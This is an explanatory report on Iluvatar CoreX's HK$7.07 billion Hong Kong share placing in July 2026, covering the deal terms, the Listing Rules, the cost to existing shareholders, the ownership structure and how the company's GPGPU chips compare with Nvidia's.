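# Iluvatar CoreX's $902 million Hong Kong share sale of July 2026

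## What happened in July 2026, and who is Iluvatar CoreX?

Shanghai Iluvatar CoreX Semiconductor is a Chinese company that designs chips for artificial intelligence. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026. On 9 July, the company agreed to sell 14,857,000 new shares at HK$476 each, and the sale closed on 13 July. The sale raised HK$7,071.9 million, or HK$7,033.5 million after commissions and expenses, according to Iluvatar CoreX's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company raised almost twice as much as it had in January, while selling about 58% as many shares.

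The July sale was a placing, in which a listed company sells shares to a few chosen investors that banks find for it and makes no offer to the public. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Huatai and J.P. Morgan found the investors. The buyers paid 15% less than the last closing price for H shares, which are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China that trade on the Hong Kong exchange in Hong Kong dollars. *Kirkland Represents Iluvatar CoreX on its HK$7.07 Billion H-Share Placing* (2026), by the company's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, lists supply and procurement ahead of research among the uses of the money.

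Headlines gave two different dollar figures for the sale. On 8 July, before the launch, *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* (Dina, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company wanted to raise about $850 million. The agreement signed the next morning fixed the price and the number of shares, for a total of HK$7,071.9 million. That is $902 million at roughly HK$7.84 to the US dollar, the rate that *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) used that day.

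The company may have sold more shares than it first planned. At HK$476 a share, it would have needed to sell only about 14.0 million to raise $850 million, and exchange rates cannot account for the extra $52 million. AllMind's *Why is Shanghai Iluvatar CoreX SemiCon stock surging today?*, an automated market summary, uses the word "upsized" and gives a price range of HK$476 to HK$498.40, but it cites no source for either. Alternatively, the $850 million may just have been a loose early estimate.

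The sources also give different dates for the announcement. Kirkland & Ellis gives 10 July, but 9 July is correct, because the company signed the agreement before the market opened that day and Cao had published the terms by 1 p.m.

Several other companies were selling shares in Hong Kong the same week as Iluvatar CoreX. Zhipu AI, an AI model developer that had listed in the city on the same January day as Iluvatar CoreX, launched a placing of HK$31.4 billion. The chipmaker Nexchip and the Apple supplier Luxshare, both mainland firms, were also selling shares, and The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise $68 billion* (2026) put the combined total at up to HK$68 billion. Kirkland & Ellis called the Iluvatar CoreX deal the largest H-share placing in the semiconductor sector since the start of 2026. That record covers only semiconductor companies, and Zhipu was raising more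 than four times as much in the same few days.

### A chip company without a factory

Iluvatar CoreX registered in Shanghai on 29 December 2015. Its founder, Li Yunpeng, had been a research and development director at the American software company Oracle, according to Caproasia's *China AI GPU (Graphics Processing Unit) Startup Shanghai Iluvatar CoreX Semiconductor* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX's *Annual Report 2025* lists several senior managers who joined in 2018. Sun Yile, who now leads chip research and development, joined in January after eleven years at the Shanghai arm of the American chipmaker AMD. Liu Yuan, now in charge of bringing chips into mass production, followed from AMD in March, and Zou Xuan joined in September to supervise chip development. These dates are consistent with the company starting chip design in 2018, about two years after its founding.

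They set out to design a GPGPU, a general-purpose graphics processor. An ordinary graphics processor draws images by running the same small calculation on many pixels at once. A GPGPU lets programmers use that ability for other work, such as running AI models, which need huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time.

Such chips have two main uses in AI, training and inference. Training builds a model. The chips repeatedly process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, such as a question typed into a chatbot. Computing power and the ability to link many chips together matter more for training, while quick replies and a low cost per answer matter more for inference. Iluvatar CoreX sells the TG series (Tiangai) for training and the ZK series (Zhikai) for inference.

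Iluvatar CoreX is "fabless", meaning that it designs these chips but owns no fabrication plant. It sends each design to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that forms the circuits on silicon wafers. Another contractor packages and tests the chips, and a third mounts them on circuit boards. Iluvatar CoreX also buys memory and design software, and licenses some blocks of circuitry.

The arrangement spares Iluvatar CoreX the cost of a chip plant but leaves it dependent on other firms' capacity. Its five largest suppliers accounted for 57.0% of its purchases in 2025, and the largest alone for 32.9%. The company listed its reliance on contract manufacturers among its main risks, but said that alternative suppliers exist and that no shortage had materially harmed it that year.

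Iluvatar CoreX was small relative to the sums it was raising. It had 759 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and that year it lost RMB1,003.7 million on revenue of RMB1,033.6 million.

### Who owns it and who runs it

Centurium Capital, an investment firm, has the largest interest in the company. In March 2026, funds under its owner, Li Hui, had an interest in 61.4 million shares, or 24.12% of the company. An investment arm of the state-controlled bank ICBC holds 46.1% of one of the main funds as a limited partner, which means it has no say in the fund's management. Another early backer, Hainan Shuxin, had 6.76% of the company. The company's lawyers also named Cedarlake Capital, Focustar Capital and HOPU Investments among its supporters.

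Like Centurium, Gai Lujiang, the chairman and chief executive, has a large stake, at 21.25%, but his voting power exceeds his economic interest. The shares are held by a set of partnerships, several of which exist to reward staff, and Gai controls them because he owns the company that acts as their general partner. In March 2026, 512 current and former employees and other participants had a claim on the economic value of about 33.7 million of the 54.0 million shares. According to the annual report, the structure is designed to let management keep the votes.

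Adding the two stakes together would count 8.9 million shares twice. One of Gai's partnerships holds those shares, but a Centurium fund owns most of that partnership, so disclosure rules include them in both stakes. With those shares counted once, the two camps together held about 41.9% of the company before the placing.

Local governments are involved on a smaller scale. About 9.2 million of the company's shares, or 3.6% of the total in March, are unlisted, and nearly all of these belong to five funds backed by public bodies in Qingdao, Beijing, Shanghai and Sichuan.

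Gai's official biography says he joined in July 2020 and became a director that October, but it doesn't say when he became chief executive. A digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025) says the founder left in 2021 and Diao Shijing, a former chief executive, formally left in May 2025. The digest is a weak source because it is AI-generated and misdates the company's IPO by a year.

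His background is in finance. He worked as an accountant and auditor, including nearly seven years at Deloitte in Beijing, and then headed risk control at an asset manager. People such as Sun and Lu Chien-Ping, a former Nvidia architect who leads the company's research institute, are responsible for the technical side.

Hong Kong's corporate governance code recommends that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. Iluvatar CoreX disclosed that Gai holds both posts, arguing that a single leader makes decisions consistently and quickly and that the board can still outvote him. The board's three independent directors, out of nine, lend that last point some support. But four directors are executives, including Gai, who also votes about a fifth of the shares.

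### The January listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, usually with a listing on an exchange. Iluvatar CoreX opened its IPO on 30 December 2025, offering 25,431,800 H shares at HK$144.60 each. These shares made up one tenth of the company after the offering. The IPO raised about HK$3.68 billion, or HK$3.5093 billion after fees and expenses.

Before the offer opened, a group of cornerstone investors had committed to about 43% of the shares. Cornerstone investors promise in advance to buy a fixed amount at the offer price, and in return they receive a guaranteed allocation. Caixin named the Hong Kong unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, UBS Asset Management in Singapore and the investment arm of the AI firm Fourth Paradigm. Such investors also accept a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. (The term covers promises by a company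 not to issue new shares, too.)

Investors in the Hong Kong public offering ordered more than 400 times the shares available, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), which advised the banks on the IPO. The multiple was so high partly because the public portion was small. Only 10% of the offer was initially set aside for the Hong Kong public, according to Zhitong Finance's *Tianshu Zhixin (09903) plans to sell 254.318 million H shares globally* (the headline should say 25.4318 million). That is roughly 2.5 million shares, worth HK$368 million. Cornerstone investors had committed to another 43% of the offer.

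The first day of trading was more mixed than the company's publicity suggested. A press release, ACN Newswire's *Iluvatar CoreX Soars by 31.54% in Trading Debut* (2026), highlighted the opening price, which works out at about HK$190. The shares closed that day at HK$156.80, which was 8.4% above the offer price but more than a sixth below the opening price. They rose much further afterwards, closing at HK$560 on 8 July, nearly four times the offer price.

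The cornerstone investors' lock-ups had just expired when the company sold its new shares, and Cao noted that this freed a significant block of existing shares for sale. The staff partnerships still could not sell, because Chinese company law bars them from doing so for twelve months after the listing, until January 2027.

The main events between the two share sales were these:

- 30 December 2025: The company launched its IPO at HK$144.60 a share, and investors had until 5 January to apply.
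- 8 January 2026: Trading began in Hong Kong under the stock code 9903.
- 13 February: Wang Peng became chief financial officer. His predecessor, Yang Lei, stayed on as a vice president for investor relations and strategic investment.
- 30 March: The board issued its first annual report since the listing.
- 29 June: Shareholders held their annual general meeting, and the company adopted a new share award scheme for staff.
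- 8 July: Word of a share sale of about $850 million reached the press.
- 9 July: The company signed the placing agreement before the market opened, and its shares rose during the morning.
- 13 July: The placing closed, which took the company's total to 269,174,736 shares.

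## How was the sale carried out, and what did it cost existing shareholders?

Iluvatar CoreX could sell new shares in July without a shareholder vote because its shareholders had given the board a general mandate at the annual general meeting on 29 June. The mandate allowed the board to issue new shares equal to up to 20% of the shares then in existence, or 50,863,547 shares, according to the company's announcement of the sale terms, *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026).

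Hong Kong companies commonly ask for such a mandate every year, so the request was no sign that a sale was coming. The circular of 5 June, which the financial data site etnet lists among the company's filings, also sought permission to buy shares back. The placing used 29.21% of the mandate.

### Four days from signing to closing

The company signed the placing agreement on Thursday 9 July and published the terms at 8:06 that morning. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Huatai ran the sale as "overall coordinators". The fourth bank, J.P. Morgan, was a passive bookrunner, a role that usually brings a share of the fees but no control over the orders.

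The banks acted as Iluvatar CoreX's agents on a best-effort basis, meaning they agreed to look for buyers but had no duty to buy unsold shares themselves. The company therefore bore the risk of a shortfall, which banks take on for a fee in an underwritten sale. That risk was probably small by the time of signing, because banks normally collect orders before they fix the price.

The buyers had to be at least six professional or institutional investors with no connection to the company. The minimum was six because Hong Kong's rules require a company to name the buyers if there are fewer, but allow a general description otherwise. Iluvatar CoreX did not name the buyers on 9 July or in its interim results in August. The completion notice, as summarised in TMTPost's *天数智芯：完成根据一般授权配售新H股* (2026), also gives only the minimum of six.

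The company said it expected no buyer to become a substantial shareholder, which in Hong Kong means holding at least 10% of the votes. Outsiders learn little from this, because the whole placing came to 5.52% of the enlarged company, and a buyer could have reached 10% only by already owning a large stake.

The sale could not be completed unless the exchange approved the listing of the new shares and the company obtained any approvals that mainland Chinese regulators required. The banks could waive all the other conditions, which included legal opinions on American and Chinese law and the accuracy of what the company had told them about itself. The banks could also refuse to complete if war, a trading halt or a serious worsening of the markets or the business made the sale impracticable "in the sole judgment of the Placing Agents". From Thursday morning until Monday, the company had a fixed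 price but no money, and the banks had fairly broad grounds to withdraw. They did not withdraw, and the sale closed on 13 July.

As a mainland company selling shares abroad, Iluvatar CoreX also had to report the sale to the China Securities Regulatory Commission. Because the company was already listed in Hong Kong, the filing was due within three working days after the sale was completed, and the regulator did not have to clear the placing in advance. The banks still insisted on seeing a near-final draft of the filing before closing.

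Under a lock-up in the agreement, the company could not issue more shares or announce a plan to do so until 11 October, 90 days after closing, without the written consent of the three coordinators. The only exceptions were the placing shares and awards under the new staff share scheme. On 20 August, the board proposed a capitalisation issue, which would give every holder two free new shares for each share held. On the published terms, this needed the coordinators' consent, so the company presumably obtained it. The coordinators had little reason to object, since a free issue to all holders raises no money and leaves each holder's percentage stake unchanged.

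The company disclosed no lock-up on the buyers. They were apparently free to resell as soon as their shares began trading.

### Who received the money?

Cao's headline called the July sales "secondary placements", a phrase that can also describe early investors selling their own shares. In this case, the company created every share that it sold. The total number of shares rose from 254,317,736 to 269,174,736, which is exactly the number placed. The largest holders owned as many shares afterwards as before: 54,034,125 in the staff partnerships that Gai Lujiang controls and 52,452,943 in the Centurium funds. (The Centurium figure leaves out the shares that also count towards Gai's stake.)

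All the net proceeds went to Iluvatar CoreX. Early investors whose lock-ups had ended could sell in the market that week, but any such sales were separate from the placing.

### What the Listing Rules allowed

Iluvatar CoreX signed the agreement on the morning of 9 July, six months and a day after its shares began trading on 8 January. Rule 10.08 of the Listing Rules largely explains the timing. In a listing decision, HKEX, the company that runs the exchange, summarised the rule as barring a listed company from issuing further shares, or agreeing to issue them, within six months of its first day of trading. Iluvatar CoreX therefore could not sign an agreement until after 8 July, even if it planned to complete the sale later.

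Two other companies that listed in January moved just as fast. Like Iluvatar, Zhipu began trading on 8 January and signed before the market opened on 9 July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). (Zhipu's listed company was called Knowledge Atlas until it became Z.AI later that month, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026).) Biren, a Shanghai rival that also designs GPGPUs, began trading on 2 January and signed on Saturday 4 July, two days after its six months ended, according to Biren Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026).

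All three had obtained new mandates in June, so they already had permission when the ban ended. Chinese companies whose financial year ends in December usually hold their annual meetings by the end of June, so the timing is weaker evidence of planning than it looks.

The sale did not come sooner because of Rule 10.08. The reasons the company wanted more money at the first opportunity have to be sought in its finances. Competition for investors' money may also have hurried the sale, since several technology companies were raising funds in the same fortnight and a company that waited risked finding that investors had already spent their cash.

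Rule 10.07, in HKEX's *Equity Securities*, similarly bars controlling shareholders from selling during the first six months after a listing. It probably did not apply at Iluvatar CoreX, because a controlling shareholder normally holds at least 30% of the votes, and neither Gai nor Centurium had that much.

Rule 13.36 governed the size and price of the placing. It allows a general mandate to cover up to 20% of a company's existing shares, and the placing was far below that limit, at 5.84%. The rule has also long barred companies from using a general mandate to place shares for cash at a discount of 20% or more to a benchmark price, unless they can show serious financial trouble or other exceptional circumstances. The benchmark is the higher of the closing price on the day of the agreement and the average closing price over the previous five trading days. Companies that sign before the market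 opens generally use the previous day's close in place of the closing price on the day of the agreement, as all three companies did here.

The price limit came much closer to affecting the sale. Iluvatar CoreX's shares had been falling, so the five-day average of HK$590.70 was higher than the last close of HK$560 and became the benchmark. The sale price of HK$476 was 15% below the last close but 19.42% below the benchmark. It had to be above HK$472.56, and was only HK$3.44 higher.

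The board therefore gave almost the largest discount it could without calling a special vote. This also fits AllMind's unsourced price range, which started at HK$476. If that range is right, the banks had almost no room to go lower.

### What the sale cost existing shareholders

Commissions and expenses, the smaller cost, came to HK$38.4 million, about 0.5% of the money raised, or HK$2.59 a share. The January IPO, which needed a prospectus and a public offer, cost about 4.6% of the money it raised.

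The discount cost far more. Each new share sold for HK$84 less than the last closing price of HK$560, which comes to HK$1,248 million across 14,857,000 shares. That figure is a useful starting point for working out what existing shareholders gave up, though the company could not simply have sold the shares at HK$560, since a seller of so many shares at once normally has to accept less than the market price.

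At HK$560 a share, the company was worth about HK$142.4 billion before the sale. Adding the new money and dividing by the new number of shares gives the theoretical price after the issue:

(254,317,736 × HK$560 + 14,857,000 × HK$476) ÷ 269,174,736 = HK$555.36

On this calculation, each existing share lost HK$4.64, or 0.83% of its HK$560 value, before commissions and expenses. That loss totalled about HK$1.18 billion across existing shareholders. The buyers gained the same amount, because they paid HK$476 for shares with a theoretical value of HK$555.36. Commissions and expenses took another HK$0.14 from each existing share, bringing the loss to about 0.85%.

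This loss is much smaller than the dilution, the fall in each existing holder's percentage of the company. The new shares made up 5.52% of the enlarged company, so every existing holder's percentage shrank by that proportion. A holder with 10% before the placing would have had about 9.45% after it, but of a company with HK$7 billion more in cash.

Existing shareholders' loss equals the dilution multiplied by the discount, and 5.52% of 15% is 0.83%. If the company had sold the new shares at HK$560, existing holders' percentage stakes would have fallen just as far, but the theoretical share price would have stayed at HK$560 before costs. They would have lost the full 5.52% if the company had given the shares away.

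The sale still diluted existing shareholders' voting power. The staff partnerships' stake fell from 21.25% to 20.07% and the Centurium funds' stake fell from 20.62% to 19.49%, which reduced their combined stake from 41.87% to 39.56%. Each existing share also gets a smaller fraction of any future profit, so the company has to earn enough with the new cash to make up the difference.

The loss is 0.83% only if the shares were worth HK$560 each and a dollar in the company's bank account is worth a dollar to its shareholders. Using the five-day average price instead of HK$560 raises the loss to about 1.1%. If the shares were worth less than HK$476, the buyers overpaid and existing holders gained. How much the company's cash is worth to shareholders depends on how well the managers spend it.

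The market price was above HK$555 on the morning of 9 July. Cao reported that the shares were up 7.8%, at HK$603.50. Investors may have welcomed the extra cash, or the company's success in finding buyers for so many shares. But Zhipu's shares also rose by as much as 9% that morning, so part of the gain may have come from wider enthusiasm for Chinese AI companies.

### How the Zhipu and Biren placings compared

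The three placings were similar enough that comparing them shows which of Iluvatar CoreX's terms were unusual. The cost and theoretical loss percentages in this table are calculated from the companies' own figures, and the loss excludes commissions and expenses.

| | Iluvatar CoreX | Zhipu | Biren |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First day of trading | 8 January | 8 January | 2 January |
| Agreement signed | 9 July | 9 July | 4 July |
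| Gross proceeds (HK$ million) | 7,071.9 | 31,410.6 | 7,068.6 |
| Placing price | HK$476.00 | HK$1,588.00 | HK$46.20 |
| Discount to last close | 15.00% | 12.99% | 9.94% |
| Discount to five-day average | 19.42% | 6.72% | 17.53% |
| New shares as part of enlarged company | 5.52% | 4.25% | 5.90% |
| Costs as part of gross proceeds | 0.54% | 0.11% | 0.44% |
| Theoretical loss to existing holders | 0.83% | 0.55% | 0.59% |
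| Company lock-up after closing | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Iluvatar CoreX sold at the largest discount to both the last close and the five-day average price, and its shareholders bore the largest theoretical loss. The gap between its discount and Biren's was wide against the last close but much narrower against the five-day average. Both chip companies sold stock after their share prices had fallen, whereas Zhipu's last close was about 7% above its five-day average.

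The timing may also have hurt Iluvatar CoreX's sale. Biren had just raised HK$7 billion from investors interested in the same kind of company, in a sale that closed on 8 July, according to Fangda Partners (2026), Biren's lawyers on Chinese law. Zhipu launched its much larger sale on the same morning as Iluvatar CoreX. However, none of the companies has attributed its discount to timing, and investors may simply have liked Iluvatar CoreX less.

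Iluvatar CoreX also paid the most, at HK$38.4 million. Zhipu paid HK$35.7 million, although it raised far more. Biren paid HK$31.0 million to raise almost the same amount as Iluvatar CoreX, so the lower percentage fees that larger sales usually carry cannot explain that difference. Iluvatar CoreX used four banks, Biren two and Zhipu one.

The Iluvatar CoreX sale, which Kirkland & Ellis reported as a semiconductor record, raised only HK$3.3 million more than Biren's before costs, a difference of less than 0.05%. After costs, Biren received HK$4.1 million more than Iluvatar CoreX.

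### Was a placing fair to existing shareholders?

The main alternative was a rights issue, in which a company offers new shares to all existing shareholders in proportion to what they own. A discount then does little harm, because the shareholders who bear its cost can also buy at the low price. Those who do not want more shares can often sell their right to buy them.

A rights issue takes weeks, during which the share price can fall sharply. If it drops below the offer price, few holders will take up their rights, and the company needs underwriters or has to accept less money. Iluvatar CoreX's last close was already 5.2% below its five-day average when it signed. The placing let it fix a price on Thursday and receive the cash on Monday. The board called the sale an effective and timely way to raise capital and said it would broaden the shareholder base.

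This faster method gave existing holders no right to take part. A small investor with 1,000 shares would have needed about 58 more to keep the same percentage of the company. These would have cost about HK$27,600 at the placing price, compared with about HK$35,000 in the market that morning. The discount went instead to investors whom the banks had chosen and the company did not name.

Some large shareholders may have been invited to buy. In Zhipu's placing, existing shareholders were among the buyers, and the top 20 investors received about 80% of the shares, according to a Bloomberg report that The Standard cited. No similar breakdown has appeared for Iluvatar CoreX. The company's sale excluded connected buyers, including Gai's partnerships and the Centurium funds, but an unconnected fund that already owned shares could have bought more.

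Under that rule, the partnerships and the Centurium funds could not buy at HK$476. They bore their full part of the cost, about HK$494 million of the HK$1.18 billion, so they had as much reason as any small investor to want a higher price. This is the best reason to doubt that insiders arranged a cheap sale for themselves.

In a placing, some investors also hear about the sale before others. HKEX's rules require companies to keep inside information strictly confidential until they announce it, and not to put anyone in a privileged position to trade. Banks usually have the investors they approach agree not to trade until the announcement. Word of this sale reached the press a day before the company published anything. The leak shows that the information had spread beyond the people who needed it, though not that anyone traded on it.

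When shareholders voted for the mandate on 29 June, they accepted that such a sale was possible, but they did not know the price or the buyers. The placing left 36.0 million shares of the mandate unused, about 13% of the enlarged company. Once the lock-up ended on 11 October, the board could sell more shares in the same way, without another vote, until the mandate ran out.

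## What does the company make, and how good are its chips?

Iluvatar CoreX makes TG chips for training AI models and ZK chips for inference. In January 2026 it added a third product line, Tongyang, for "edge" computing, which means running AI close to where the data is produced, such as in a factory or beside a road, instead of in a data centre.

The company released its newest flagship chip, TG Gen 4, in July 2026, the same month as the share sale. The company's half-year results describe the chip's features but don't give its memory size, bandwidth, arithmetic speed or power use. TG Gen 1, the oldest chip, has the fullest public figures, so comparisons with Nvidia have to start with that chip.

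### How such a chip works

Cheng writes in *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval* that a computer's main processor, the CPU, acts as a control centre and is good at decisions and branching logic. A GPGPU instead runs thousands of threads at once, each a short series of steps applied to its own piece of data.

TG Gen 4 uses a design called SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"). The chip sends one instruction to a group of threads, and each thread carries it out on different numbers. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer writes the steps for adding one pair, and the chip repeats them for every pair. Sharing instructions leaves more room on the silicon for arithmetic. But when threads in a group need to do different things, the chip has to run one set of steps while the other threads wait.

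The arithmetic happens in several kinds of unit. Scalar units handle single numbers, such as a count of how many steps remain. Vector units apply one operation to a row of numbers. Tensor units multiply whole blocks of numbers, and they do most of the arithmetic for language models, which consist largely of such multiplications. Iluvatar CoreX said TG Gen 4 supports all three kinds of calculation efficiently.

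The Ascend 910 from Huawei, the leading Chinese rival, has separate cores for multiplying blocks of numbers and for working with vectors, according to *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating trillions of atoms with such chips. Iluvatar CoreX's design is closer to Nvidia's, which should make it easier to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips.

### Why memory bandwidth matters so much

A model's knowledge is stored in billions of numbers called weights, which the chip keeps in memory beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is how much data can move from that memory to the processor each second.

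A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses. This sets a rough upper limit on the speed for a single user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Take Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, which served as a test case in *Trident* (2026), a paper on running AI code faster. If each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, the chip must read about 16 gigabytes (GB) per token. TG Gen 1 has a published bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes, or 1,200 GB, per second:

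1,200 ÷ 16 = 75 tokens per second

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, lists the bandwidth of Nvidia's H100 as 3,350 GB per second. At that bandwidth, the H100 can generate at most about 209 tokens per second with the same model. Both chips are slower in practice because they also have to read a stored record of the conversation and never use their full bandwidth.

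Arithmetic speed barely matters in this example. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 16 billion calculations. Each second, TG Gen 1 can perform 147 trillion, enough for roughly 9,200 tokens. With one user, its tensor units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this by serving many users together, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's text.

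Reducing the weights to 8 bits each shrinks Qwen3-8B to about 8 GB and doubles the limit on TG Gen 1 to 150 tokens per second, though the model may become slightly less accurate.

Many models are too big for one chip. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, has 671 billion weights. Even at 8 bits each, they would fill at least 21 TG Gen 1 cards with 32 GB each, not counting the memory needed for conversations. The cards would have to exchange partial results for every token, so slow links between them would delay the answer however fast each card was.

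### The TG series, from Gen 1 to Gen 4

The first TG chip, sold as the Tiangai-100, appeared in 2021. The English-language press called it Big Island. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it with a 7-nanometre process, according to Wccftech's *China Readies Its First 7nm Big Island GPU for Cloud Computing*. It had 24 billion transistors and used 300 watts. Its stated speed was 147 TFLOPS (trillion calculations a second) on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. TechPowerUp listed 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, and noted that the speeds were company claims.

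TG Gen 1 was a real achievement for a company that began designing chips around 2018, but it did not match the leading chip of the time, Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020. The A100 could manage 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, more than double TG Gen 1's speed, and had more than twice the memory and about 70% more bandwidth. Wccftech nevertheless said in its headline that TG Gen 1 would offer twice the performance of competitors in half the chip area.

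TrendForce's *China’s Iluvatar CoreX Reportedly to Unveil 2026–28 GPU Roadmap* gives each chip's "total processing performance", a measure from US export rules that multiplies arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each number. The Tiangai-100 scores 2,352 and the next model, the Tiangai-150, scores 3,040. Dividing by 16 gives 147 TFLOPS for the Tiangai-100, which matches the earlier reports, and 190 TFLOPS for the Tiangai-150. If the Tiangai-150 is TG Gen 2, as seems likely, the second generation was about 29% faster than the first and still well short of the A100.

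TG Gen 3 followed in the third quarter of 2024, according to a machine-translated news item on Webull. The company's annual report for 2025 describes the series only in general terms, with "optimized" cores and memory and support for clusters of many chips. It gives no figures that distinguish Gen 3 from its predecessors.

TG Gen 4 followed about two years later. Iluvatar CoreX said it had optimised the chip for attention, mixture-of-experts models and two ways of dividing a model's work among chips. These optimisations are aimed at real problems in running large models.

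Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. In the sentence "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry", attention helps the model link "it" to "dog". A prompt twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons between tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. At 8 bits per weight, the chips read only roughly 37 GB for each token, but the operator has to keep all 671 GB in memory because the next token may need different experts. Such models suit chips with plenty of memory and fast links.

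The company also listed "PD separation", which means running prefill (processing the user's prompt) and decode (generating the answer) on separate groups of chips. In prefill, a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it reads the weights once for many tokens and is limited by arithmetic speed. Decode produces one token at a time, so bandwidth is the limit, as in the Qwen3-8B example. If one chip does both jobs, a long prompt from one user can interrupt answers to others. The gain from separating them depends on links fast enough to carry the stored results of prefill to the decode chips.

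"AF separation" presumably means a similar split inside the model, with attention running on some chips and the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts, on others. Attention needs memory for each user's conversation, while the experts run most efficiently when they process tokens from many users at once.

Other companies already support the split between reading and writing. Nvidia has announced Rubin CPX, a chip specifically for the reading stage, and Huawei markets its Atlas 350 card for the same purpose. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) include a test of Nvidia chips with separate software engines for the two stages. TG Gen 4 needs these features to compete, but they do not by themselves put it ahead. Iluvatar has not explained which circuits it changed to support them, or how much faster the features make the chip.

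### The ZK and Tongyang lines

ZK chips have stronger units for integer (whole-number) arithmetic than the training chips need. A finished model can often run on 8-bit integers with little loss of quality, while training usually needs more precision. Iluvatar CoreX said the next ZK generation would support more low-precision formats and let one model mix several. As the bandwidth calculation shows, halving the bits per number can roughly double the speed for one user.

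The ZK series has become the larger business, with two and a half times the TG series' revenue in the first half of 2026. Its customers include internet companies, hospitals, banks and shops. The company attributed the series' growth partly to an advanced version with better performance and a higher price, but it did not give that version's specifications in its results either.

Tongyang products combine a CPU and a GPU. They offer 100 to 300 TOPS, or trillion operations a second, according to TrendForce (2026). The company described this as "dense" performance, which counts only calculations the chip actually performs. That makes it a fairer measure than the "sparse" figure chipmakers often quote, which is up to twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip half the numbers.

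The company compared Tongyang with Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, which flattered Tongyang because Nvidia already had a faster edge product, the Jetson AGX Thor. Thor can perform 517 trillion 8-bit calculations a second and uses 40 to 130 watts, according to *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot-control models. If the Tongyang figures also refer to 8-bit calculations, Thor is about 1.7 times as fast as the top of the Tongyang range.

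Published speeds can vary even for Nvidia's products. *VLA-HWBench* lists Nvidia's Thor at 258 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, while *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* lists it at 400. Their bandwidth figures are close, at 273 and 270 GB per second. By the rule used for Qwen3-8B, that bandwidth would limit Thor to about 17 tokens per second, which is one reason edge devices tend to run smaller models.

### Can customers use their existing software?

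Most AI developers have built their programs around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A customer who buys another company's chip has to rewrite that code or find a way to run it unchanged, which can cost more than the customer saves on the hardware.

Iluvatar CoreX introduced a new software platform in 2025 with "native compatibility with mainstream GPU programming models", which almost certainly means mainly CUDA, though the company did not name it. It said the platform had improved the efficiency of moving code by more than 80%, and that developers could move an operator (a small routine, such as one that multiplies two blocks of numbers) within minutes.

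Code that runs correctly after such a move can still run slowly. Programmers tune operators to the memory and arithmetic units of a particular chip, so one written for an Nvidia chip may leave much of another chip unused. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which trained DeepSeek-V4 models further on a Huawei Ascend system, reorganised 14 operators without changing their mathematics. This made them 2.06 times as fast on average and 11.90 times as fast at best. Operators that already used all the available bandwidth gained only a few percent.

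The company says its libraries of ready-made operators are generally more than 20% faster than the previous version. It also says a toolkit for large models improved the processing of long texts by more than 50% and raised the use of the system's computing power by more than 60%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting figures. "Model FLOPs utilisation", the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work on a model, would be more informative. The company called its utilisation "industry-leading" but gave no figure.

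The software effort also includes DeepSpark, an open-source community through which the company and others have adapted more than 650 AI models to its chips. In January, an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Challenges Nvidia in Three-Year Development Plan* (2026) put the number at more than 400. Most of the 650 are probably not large language models, since the annual report counted only "dozens" of large models. Older image-recognition systems and similar programs still have many industrial uses, so the library is valuable to hospitals and factories, but the total is a poor guide to how well the chips run the latest chatbots.

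The company's boldest software claim is about clusters. Training a big model can take thousands of chips, which repeatedly exchange results and wait for the slowest to finish. Failures are routine in clusters that large. If each card failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose five or six a day, and the software would have to keep the job running despite those failures.

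Iluvatar CoreX said its communication software stably supports clusters of 10,000 cards and had made communication between machines about 30% more efficient. It also said leading model developers had production clusters, but didn't name the developers or give the clusters' sizes. These statements don't establish whether anyone has trained a model on 10,000 of its cards. Readers could tell if the company named a customer and reported how long a training run lasted and how many times it was interrupted.

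### The plan to overtake Nvidia

On 26 January 2026, less than three weeks after its listing, the company published a roadmap of four chip architectures. An architecture is a basic design that several products can share. The names come from stars in the Big Dipper, and each has a target among Nvidia's generations, as TrendForce reported:

- Tianshu, 2025: better than Hopper, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.
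- Tianxuan, 2026: comparable to Blackwell, introduced in 2024.
- Tianji, also 2026: better than Blackwell.
- Tianquan, 2027: better than Rubin, Nvidia's generation for 2026.

On this schedule, Iluvatar CoreX would cut its lag behind Nvidia from about three years to one. After 2027, it plans to work on more experimental kinds of chip.

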